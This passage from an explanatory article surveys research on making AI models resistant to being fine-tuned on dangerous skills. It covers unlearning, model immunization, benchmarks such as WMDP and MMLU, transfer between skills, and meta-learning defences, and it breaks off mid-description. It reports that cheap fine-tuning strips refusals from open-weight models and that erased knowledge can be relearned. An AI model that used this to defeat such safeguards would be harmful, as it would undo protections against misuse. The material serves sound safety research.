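# Can an AI model be made unable to learn one skill while staying able to learn others?

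## What it means for a skill to be unlearnable

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a broad body of data through the network (for a language model, text from much of the internet) and changes the weights step by step so that the network's predictions improve. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It takes less data and computation because the model builds on what it learned in pretraining. For example, a model pretrained on a great deal of chemistry needs few examples to learn a new kind of chemistry question. This also makes it easier to teach the model skills that its developer would rather keep out of reach, so some safety researchers study whether training can make one skill hard to acquire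 while the others stay easy.

The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. More than half of the foundation models (large pretrained models meant for many uses) offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, filter its outputs and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It loses all of these options once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch off any external filter, retrain the model as they please and pass on copies that nobody can recall. Some developers now decide separately whether to release weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy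 in December 2026 that requires one approval for online service and another for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, which also publishes open-weight models, describes separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research problem in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

### Refusing, lacking and being hard to teach

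A model may fail to give a dangerous answer for quite different reasons, and discussions of AI safety often run them together.

A model may refuse a task it has the skill to do because safety training has taught it to decline. A clever prompt can sometimes get around the refusal, and fine-tuning can remove it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) cites one team that spent less than $200 on training to bring the refusal rates of several of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models close to zero.

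A model may lack a skill at present, however it is prompted. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a behavioural test to distinguish this from refusal. It counts an answer as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. Some methods of machine unlearning (further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model) meet this standard for erasure, though the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring back some of what they erased.

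A model may instead be hard to teach a skill, which concerns how it would respond to further training rather than what it can do now. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model immunization" for trying to produce models that are difficult to fine-tune on harmful tasks but still useful for others. It also notes that the field had no precise definition of an immunized model.

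A model can lack knowledge by any ordinary quiz and still be very easy to teach. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports an experiment that shows this. Two older methods had reduced a model's knowledge of a set of texts almost to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the two resulting models, along with a model that had never trained on the texts, on the same 40 examples from them. The probability of the right answers rose by 0.47 and 0.67 in the unlearned models but by only 0.05 in the model that had never trained on the texts, presumably because much of what the unlearned models had once learned was still in their weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning methods from suppressing outputs to true forgetting, and it describes true forgetting as an open problem.

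### Knowledge, skill and tendency

The kind of ability or behaviour a developer wants to block also matters. Knowledge is a stock of facts. A skill is the ability to do something, often by combining facts over several steps. A behavioural tendency is a disposition to act in some way, such as answering rudely or complying with harmful requests. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are separate problems, because networks represent the two differently. Casper and colleagues find a similar split in the evidence on training-data filtering, which means leaving unwanted material out of pretraining. Filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific domain, but not when the target is a simple propensity such as toxicity. This is likely because a few examples are enough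 to specify a tendency, whereas a science takes a great many.

The line between knowledge and skill is less clear. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", describes "derived capabilities", abilities that a model develops from particular training examples but that apply well beyond them. A model may, for instance, learn a way of reasoning from worked solutions and keep it after the solutions themselves are gone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. They found that the models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so the models could read and use facts they had not learned in training. A result about knowledge is therefore only partial evidence about the corresponding skill.

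### Measuring against an untrained network

Nobody can make a skill unlearnable in an absolute sense. Whoever holds the weights can overwrite them with random numbers and train the network afresh, and with enough data and computation the new model will learn the skill. Casper and colleagues therefore write that safeguards can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Rosati and colleagues distinguish two grades of resistance. Under strong resistance, the model stays below a chosen threshold of harmfulness however long the training runs. Under weak resistance, it crosses the threshold only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Their framework assumes that this budget is too small to train a large model from scratch, and they rely on controls on computing power to stop anyone with a larger budget.

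In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) call their approach task blocking. Its aim is that an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than use the pretrained model. They test for this by comparing the blocked model with a randomly initialised one, which has random weights and no pretraining.

Their first measure concerns data. It is the gain in performance that a pretrained model offers over a random one when both learn from the same small set of examples:

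$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{data}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}(f(\theta^{r}, D_n))$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the pretrained model and $\theta^{r}$ for the random weights. $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples of the skill, $f$ is one way of fine-tuning on them, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of ways that the adversary has the resources to try. $\mathcal{M}$ is the score after fine-tuning, where higher is better. The two maxima are the best scores reached from each starting point. If the block is perfect, the difference between them is zero or negative.

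Suppose, with invented figures, that after fine-tuning on 100 examples of the blocked skill, an ordinary pretrained model scores 85, a randomly initialized one 60 and a blocked one 62. Pretraining adds 25 points in the ordinary model (85 − 60) but only 2 in the blocked one (62 − 60), so the block has removed nearly all of the advantage. The score of 62 would be misleading without the random model's score for comparison. If the random model had scored only 30, the blocked model would still have 32 points of the original 55-point advantage.

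The second measure is for cases where examples are plentiful, so that even a random network gets there in the end and what pretraining saves is computation. It fixes a level of performance $p$ and compares the cost $C$ of reaching it from each start:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{compute}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

In another example with invented figures, a random network needs 1,000 hours of processor time to reach a score of 80, an ordinary pretrained model needs 10 and a blocked model needs 900. The block cuts the time saved over the random network from 990 hours to 100. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure but tested only the first one.

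Both measures depend on choices that a reader should check, including the collection $\mathcal{F}$ of fine-tuning methods and the task. A block that holds against every method in $\mathcal{F}$ may still fail against one that nobody tried. The task matters because a block can only remove an advantage that pretraining provides. Henderson and colleagues wanted to stop a model from identifying the subject's gender in short professional biographies, but a random network learned to do this with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage to remove. They had to replace all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task hard enough to be informative.

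The random baseline is open to question. It sets a severe standard for a large language model, because a network that has never trained on language can learn very little from 100 written examples, while a blocked model that keeps its command of English can use it on every new task, including the blocked one. Most people who found one open-weight model blocked would also not start from a random network, since they could download another model of similar ability. A comparable unblocked model is therefore often a more useful baseline in practice, and the developer's gain from the block is how much harder the skill is to teach to the blocked model than to the unblocked one.

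### What a test has to report

A block can succeed on one count and fail on another, so any test of one has to report four things:

- how well the model performs on the blocked skill after someone has fine-tuned it on that skill;
- the recovery cost, i.e., the data, computation or money needed to bring the skill back to the level of a comparable unblocked model;
- how well the model performs on benign skills, above all in the adjacent domain, the harmless subjects closest to the blocked one;
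- retained learnability, i.e., how easily the model can still learn benign skills that it does not yet have.

Developers seldom publish tests of how capable a model becomes when it is fine-tuned for a particular skill. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, after fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Rosati and colleagues also require that the attack use different examples from those used to build the defence, since a developer will not know what data an attacker has.

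Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how hard it is to recover a skill. They count training steps, units of text, computation or human effort, and the choice can make a method look better than it is. Casper and colleagues warn that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data adds much of a barrier.

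Researchers measure retained learnability, the model's ability to learn other skills, least often. Henderson and colleagues checked that their blocked model could still do its intended task, but left whether it could learn other benign tasks to future work. Rosati and colleagues include the property in their framework as "trainability" but call it optional, because a defence still protects without it. They add that, without it, people who want to train the model for harmless purposes would have a strong motive to undo the defence.

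Rosati and colleagues immunized a small Llama 2 chat model and then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers. After 75 steps, its answers scored 1.22 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. The immunized model also predicted ordinary text about as well as before. But it failed to learn a harmless task, turning sentences about video games into structured records. If they had tested only the blocked skill and current performance, the method would have looked successful, although it had apparently made the model hard to teach in general. They present the exercise as an illustration and say that 75 steps are too few to establish resistance. More recent work has begun to address the problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, reports that its method largely preserves both the model's performance on harmless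 tasks and its ability to learn them.

### The two standard benchmarks

Most of the numbers in this field come from two sets of multiple-choice questions, one testing what a model should lose and the other testing what it should keep.

The first is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It cost over 200,000 dollars to build and consists of four-option questions written by experts on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions and the current one has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, according to *ICCU* (2026). As a proxy benchmark, WMDP tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany a dangerous capability. Publishing questions on the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to misuse it, so Li, Pan and colleagues asked about its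 precursors, neighbours and components and removed anything that reviewers judged sensitive.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and used them privately to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge of the same kind, but not that they measure skill. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

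A falling score is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues released cybersecurity documents for researchers to use as the material a model should forget, but *SHRED* found that at most 46% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions have an answer that shares even one keyword with those documents. If a method that trains on the documents lowers the score by a wide margin, it may have removed the knowledge in question or damaged the model's broader understanding of computing.

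Telling these apart requires the second benchmark, MMLU, which researchers use to check that a model has kept its general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the benchmark, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Untrained people scored 34.5%, and the paper estimated expert performance at about 89.8%.

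MMLU's average over 57 subjects can hide damage to subjects close to the removed skill. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method cut a small model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model's scores on two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, fell steeply. If all subjects count equally, a 30-point loss in two of them lowers the average by only about one point. Looking at the virology questions separately only partly solves the problem, because Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of those they analysed, against an estimated 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of benign biology for a different reason: it overlaps too much with what WMDP tests. They used high-school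 and college biology instead, which overlap less with WMDP but are further from the subjects where damage is most likely.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can often answer them without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, nearly twice the score expected from random guessing. A model that has lost every relevant fact could therefore still appear to know a good deal. Fine-tuning could also seem to restore the knowledge when it has only taught the model the patterns in such questions.

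One way to check whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions by shortcut is to hide the question and show only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) cautions that a right answer here does not always mean the test is flawed, because a capable model may reconstruct the question from the options and then answer it from real knowledge. It counts a shortcut only when the model picks the right option but guesses the wrong question. O'Brien and colleagues were stricter and discarded every biology question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also built a version that shows the model no options and compares the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The two formats sometimes gave different results. When they altered the internal activity of their filtered models to draw out hidden knowledge, scores rose on the multiple-choice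 questions but stayed low on the version without options. They suspect that the models had become better at guessing.

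## Why learning one skill makes related skills easier to learn

Pretraining on ordinary text gives a language model many features, which are internal patterns that respond to things like grammar, cause and effect, or the running total in a calculation. Fine-tuning on a new task mostly combines these existing features, so a model can need little training to learn a skill that nobody has taught it. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on how fast or how well a model learns another. It is the main obstacle to blocking a single skill, because the benign skills a developer wants to keep can supply most of the parts of the skill the developer wants to block.

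### What one training step does to other skills

The standard explanation of transfer starts with a single training step. A model's loss on a task measures how wrong its answers are, so learning the task means lowering the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. A step on task A changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L_A(\theta)$, where $L_A$ is the loss on A, $\nabla L_A$ is its gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The step also changes the loss on any other task B, because both tasks use the same weights:

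$$L_B(\theta - \eta \nabla L_A(\theta)) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this formula to estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance on a test example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, explains that the step lowers the test loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

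Suppose a network has only two weights and $\eta$ is 0.01. The blocked skill has the gradient (2, 2), a closely related benign skill has (2.2, 1.8), and an unrelated skill has (2, −2). The inner product for the close skill is 2.2 × 2 + 1.8 × 2 = 8, so one step of training on it lowers the blocked skill's loss by about 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. For the unrelated skill the inner product is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0, so the blocked skill's loss does not change. A step on the blocked skill itself would also lower its loss by about 0.08, because 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. At this point in training, the model would therefore learn the blocked skill just as fast if a developer withheld every example of it but kept teaching the close skill.

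Real networks have so many weights that two unrelated gradients are usually almost perpendicular, which makes their inner product close to zero. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured this in language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights. They mixed small invented tasks into ordinary training text. One task was to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary symbols. In the model with 1 billion weights, they compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient from this task, using only the neurons most involved in the task. The cosine between the two (the inner product after scaling both gradients to length one) averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. Training on ordinary text therefore taught the model next to nothing about the hidden order, and the model needed examples of the task itself to learn it.

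The formula describes one small step, whereas training takes thousands. It ignores a remainder that grows with the square of $\eta$, and its gradients are out of date as soon as the weights move, so two skills that help each other early on may conflict later. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) suggests that conflicts do most harm when one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and when the gradients change quickly as the weights move. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to that weight's past gradients, and *OptiSelect* (2026) points out that the formula omits this rescaling. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) checked such predictions by retraining models. Accounting for the optimizer improved the match between predictions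 and results by between 10% and more than 300% in four settings. The remaining error depended on the learning rate and the length of training.

More importantly for blocked skills, the formula predicts how well a model will perform after a training step, but not how easily it will learn afterwards. A step can leave the blocked skill's loss unchanged and still build a feature that makes the skill quick to learn later. Training on one skill can therefore make another easier to learn even if their inner product is currently zero.

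### How much data pretraining is worth

To measure transfer over a whole course of training, researchers have to compare models trained with and without the earlier learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the programming language Python in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained models of many sizes on Python, starting some from random weights, some after pretraining on English text, and some after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They then calculated how much extra Python data a model starting from random weights would have needed to match each pretrained model of the same size, and called this amount the effective data transferred.

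For a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model actually saw. Across their experiments with scarce data, the effective data transferred, $D_T$, followed a simple rule:

$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of weights, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. Making the model ten times larger therefore multiplies the benefit of pretraining, measured by $D_T$, by about 2.4 ($10^{0.38}$). Using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies $D_T$ by only about 1.5, so pretraining contributes a smaller share as fine-tuning data increases.

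This reverses Henderson and colleagues' data measure by fixing the score and comparing amounts of data. A perfect block would reduce $D_T$ to zero for one skill and leave it high for all the others.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended their rule to a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no fine-tuning data. They estimated that pretraining on text alone would help as much as training on 370 million characters of Python. They call the estimate speculative because it is far outside the range they tested. They also tested whether the benefit came from Python that might have been mixed into the English text. The larger models performed as if Python made up about 0.3% of their text, so the researchers added that much. If stray Python had explained the result, the amount of Python data that pretraining could replace should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most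 of the effect was genuine transfer from text.

Their experiments covered only one target, and later work has found limits to what general pretraining can do. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula in which loss depends on the amount of pretraining $p$ and the amount of fine-tuning data $f$:

$$L(p, f) = (A \, p^{-\alpha} + G) \, f^{-\beta} + E$$

As pretraining grows without limit, the term $A \, p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks to zero, but $G$, the "transfer gap", remains. Only more examples of the task can reduce the loss from $G$, and no training can remove the loss $E$. A developer would want the blocked skill to have a large transfer gap, because general training is then a poor substitute for the data the developer controls.

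Researchers still use the idea of effective data, for example to choose how much fine-tuning data to take from each subject (*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2025). But these rules predict loss, and loss is an uncertain guide to whether a model can do a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss of chemistry models fell smoothly as they grew but did not predict their performance on some specialised tasks. Nobody can yet tell from a model's general quality how close it is to a given dangerous skill.

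### How little fine-tuning has to change

If pretraining supplies most of a new skill, fine-tuning should need to change very little. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* by limiting what fine-tuning could adjust. Their method is like giving training a panel of dials, each of which shifts all of the model's weights at once in a fixed, random pattern. Training can change the weights only by turning the dials. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of dials that lets the model reach 90% of the score it gets from full fine-tuning, where training can change every weight. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for instance, the target is 76.5%.

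RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 adjustable values to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to learn to judge whether two questions meant the same. Larger models generally needed fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this number, called the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks during pretraining. It fell steadily even though the pretraining data included nothing from the six tasks, so general training was making unseen tasks easier to learn.

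In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on mathematical word problems by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) raised accuracy only to 83%.

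Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama 3 models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers to do as well.

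The number of trained parameters a model needs to learn a task, called the task's intrinsic dimension, also depends on how the training data presents the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the style of reasoning in the worked solutions. According to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), the styles that needed fewer trained parameters in that experiment also generalized better to new problems. *Effective Reasoning Chains* itself notes that the measure may reflect quirks of particular models or datasets. A low intrinsic dimension is good evidence that a model is close to having a skill, but a high one may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to teach it.

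In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in small models whose abilities they could specify exactly, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. After being fine-tuned to count a different letter, a model often seemed to have lost its original ability. In many cases the ability was still there, and fine-tuning had only added a small amount of processing on top of it, which they call a wrapper. Disabling a handful of neurons was enough to bring the old ability back.

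The researchers found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to discourage plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Early in this retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the ability, compared with 31% for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After a hundred times as much retraining, the control model had largely caught up, reaching 81%, so the surviving ability mainly made relearning faster.

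These are small models with simple skills, but the *SHRED* experiment on relearning deleted texts and recent work on reasoning support the same conclusion. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches that a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model took to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the model used some of its existing approaches more often. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the 16 answers sampled from the original model. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the original model couldn't use an approach, so the share of new approaches is probably smaller. Training may also add new skills, but much of what looks like learning a new skill seems to be bringing out what the model could already do.

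### Transfer between mathematics, code and reasoning

Developers train many current models heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so mathematics has become the usual test of whether reasoning skill spreads. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight models with strong mathematics scores and found that most models' gains had not carried over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most. In a controlled test that trained one Qwen3 model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%, while training it instead to imitate worked solutions lowered the score to 21.9%.

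Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison using mathematics problems from the same collection and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3. The table gives some of the models' scores in percent.

| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3, reinforcement | Qwen3, imitation | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3, reinforcement | Gemma 3, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
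| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| HEAD-QA (medical questions) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen3's programming but had almost no effect on Gemma 3's. Tool use improved in one model and got worse in the other. Whether learning one skill helps with another therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as the skills, so a test of transfer in one model is only limited evidence about other models.

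Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it trained on, although puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. The first-order formula does not predict this asymmetry, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. One plausible explanation is that Qwen3 had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining and that practice in almost any kind of reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

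A model can also learn a skill from another model. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or from the teacher's judgements of the student's own answers. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that distillation on code or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, even though none of the questions were about mathematics. The teacher's origin mattered more than the subject of the questions. A developer trying to keep a reasoning skill out of a model therefore could not tell what the student was learning from the teacher by checking the topics of the training data.

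Reinforcement learning has also outperformed imitation in other work. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The models improved on standard mathematics tests only after the second stage. A block on learning a skill that withstands imitation training in tests could therefore still fail against reinforcement learning, which seems better at drawing on what a model has already learned.

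### When learning one task harms another

Transfer can also be negative, as the tool-use scores show. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on a very different one, using 24 pairs such as sentiment analysis and translation. Performance on the second task generally fell. It fell further when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components, and freezing those components during training recovered part of the loss. Entanglement, the sharing of internal structure between skills, can therefore harm a skill as well as help it. In the first-order formula, the effect depends on whether the two tasks push the shared weights in the same direction.

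Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for reasoning. In their mathematical model, training makes a network more likely to use the strategies that succeeded on the training problems, including on other problems it treats as similar. Performance on a new problem improves if one of those strategies works there, but falls if the problem needs a strategy that training has made less likely, even though the network may have used that strategy successfully before.

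Blocking a skill requires a harder kind of negative transfer, in which earlier training slows later learning. Most of the evidence on negative transfer, however, concerns how well a model performs just after training on something else. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a skill the model stops showing after such training may come back quickly.

Hernandez and colleagues observed this harder kind. When trained on large amounts of Python, their smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size that started from random weights, and more data did not close the gap. They call this effect ossification, because the weights seem to have set and no longer adapt well. Ossification shows that a pretrained model can be a worse starting point than a random one, which a perfect block would have to achieve for one skill. But it appeared only in small models with plentiful data,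 and the researchers did not check whether better training settings would have removed it. People who fine-tune open-weight models usually have a large model and few examples.

### Why facts should be easier to withhold than problem-solving

These results suggest that some abilities will be much easier to keep out of a model than others. Precise facts should be among the easiest. If nothing else in the training data implies a fact, the model has to learn it from data that states it, just as Huang and colleagues' models could learn the hidden order of symbols only from examples. Fine-tuning cannot bring out facts the model never learned. A large body of such facts also contains far more information than 26 bytes, which would not hold even one short sentence.

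The scores on medical questions fit this prediction. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3's programming score by 5.9 points but its score on HEAD-QA, a test of medical questions, by only 0.9. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding gains were 10.9 and 2.6 points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Cheng and colleagues scored HEAD-QA by the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test where it could, its score rose by 4.9 points. Training on mathematics presumably taught the model no new science, but it may have helped it make better use of what it knew.

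The prediction is weaker for facts that follow from general principles, because a model that has learned chemistry can work out many properties of a compound that were not in its training data. The prediction also applies only to what is in the weights. A model can still use a missing fact if someone puts it in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did.

General problem-solving skill should be much harder to withhold than specialised facts. Many benign subjects teach it, so a model can still learn it if one of them is removed, and a little fine-tuning can be enough to bring it out. A method that did suppress it would probably damage the benign skills that depend on it, along with the model's ability to learn new ones. Most dangerous capabilities combine general skill and specialised facts, in varying proportions. A model may learn regularities from non-viral proteins that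 also hold for viral ones, and much of the skill needed for cyberattacks may come from programming in general. The more a capability depends on specialised facts, the better the chance of blocking it without blocking others.

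## Training a model to resist being taught a skill

Training usually makes related skills easier to learn, even when nobody plans it. Some researchers have tried to make a single skill harder to learn by simulating the fine-tuning they want to prevent. They repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on that skill, measure how much the copy has learned, and change the original's weights so that the next copy learns less. Henderson and colleagues did this with a small text model in 2023. Two other groups published similar defences in 2024, one for image models and one for large language models.

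### Meta-learning and its reverse

These defences build on meta-learning, which trains a model to be good at learning. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly and from few examples. It does this with two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current starting weights and trains a copy of the network on one task for a step or more. The outer loop measures the trained copy's loss on that task and changes the starting weights so that the loss would be lower next time. Repeating this over many tasks gives a starting point that suits them all. With one inner step per task, the objective is

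$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the inner loop. The expression in the large brackets is the set of weights after one training step, so MAML minimises the loss the network will have after training on a task, whereas ordinary training minimises the network's current loss, $L_i(\theta)$.

Suppose one set of starting weights has a loss of 3 on a new task, which falls to 2 after ten training steps. Another set has a loss of 5, which falls to 1 after ten steps. Ordinary training would favour the first set and MAML the second. A developer who wanted to stop the model from learning the task would look for a third set, whose loss is still about 5 after ten steps.

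High loss after fine-tuning is easy to achieve alone, since overwriting the network with noise would do it. The defences therefore add a second loss that protects the benign tasks. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, use an objective that, in simplified notation, is

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L_{blocked}(\phi(\theta))\big] + \mu \, L_{desired}(\theta)$$

Here $\phi(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, $\mathbb{E}_{\phi}$ is the average over the kinds of fine-tuning the developer simulates, and $\mu$ is the importance of the benign task. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression raises the loss on the blocked skill after fine-tuning. Many unlearning methods instead raise $L_{blocked}(\theta)$, the loss before fine-tuning, which may be why a little training often reverses them.

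The outer loop takes a lot of computation. To find the exact direction in which to change the starting weights, the developer must work out how a small change to them would alter every later step of the simulated fine-tuning. The image and language defences instead calculate the gradient for the weights at the end of the simulated run and apply it to the starting weights, as if the two sets were the same. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the result less accurate.

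### A small text model

Henderson and colleagues called their method meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They wanted a model that could identify people's professions from short biographies but could not easily learn to identify their gender, in the version of the task with neutral pronouns. They used BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT, to save computation. Training consisted of 50,000 rounds of these steps:

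1. Copy the current model and add an output layer for guessing gender.
2. Train the copy for $K$ steps on biographies labelled by gender. This inner loop imitates someone teaching the blocked skill.
3. After each of these steps, measure the copy's loss on other labelled biographies.
4. Change the original model's weights to raise the average of those losses and to lower the loss on identifying professions. This is the outer loop.
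5. Adjust the gender layer and the learning rate of the inner loop so that the next copy learns gender better.

The last step keeps the imitation teacher strong, because a defence that defeats only a weak teacher is worth little. The change to the weights in step 4 is

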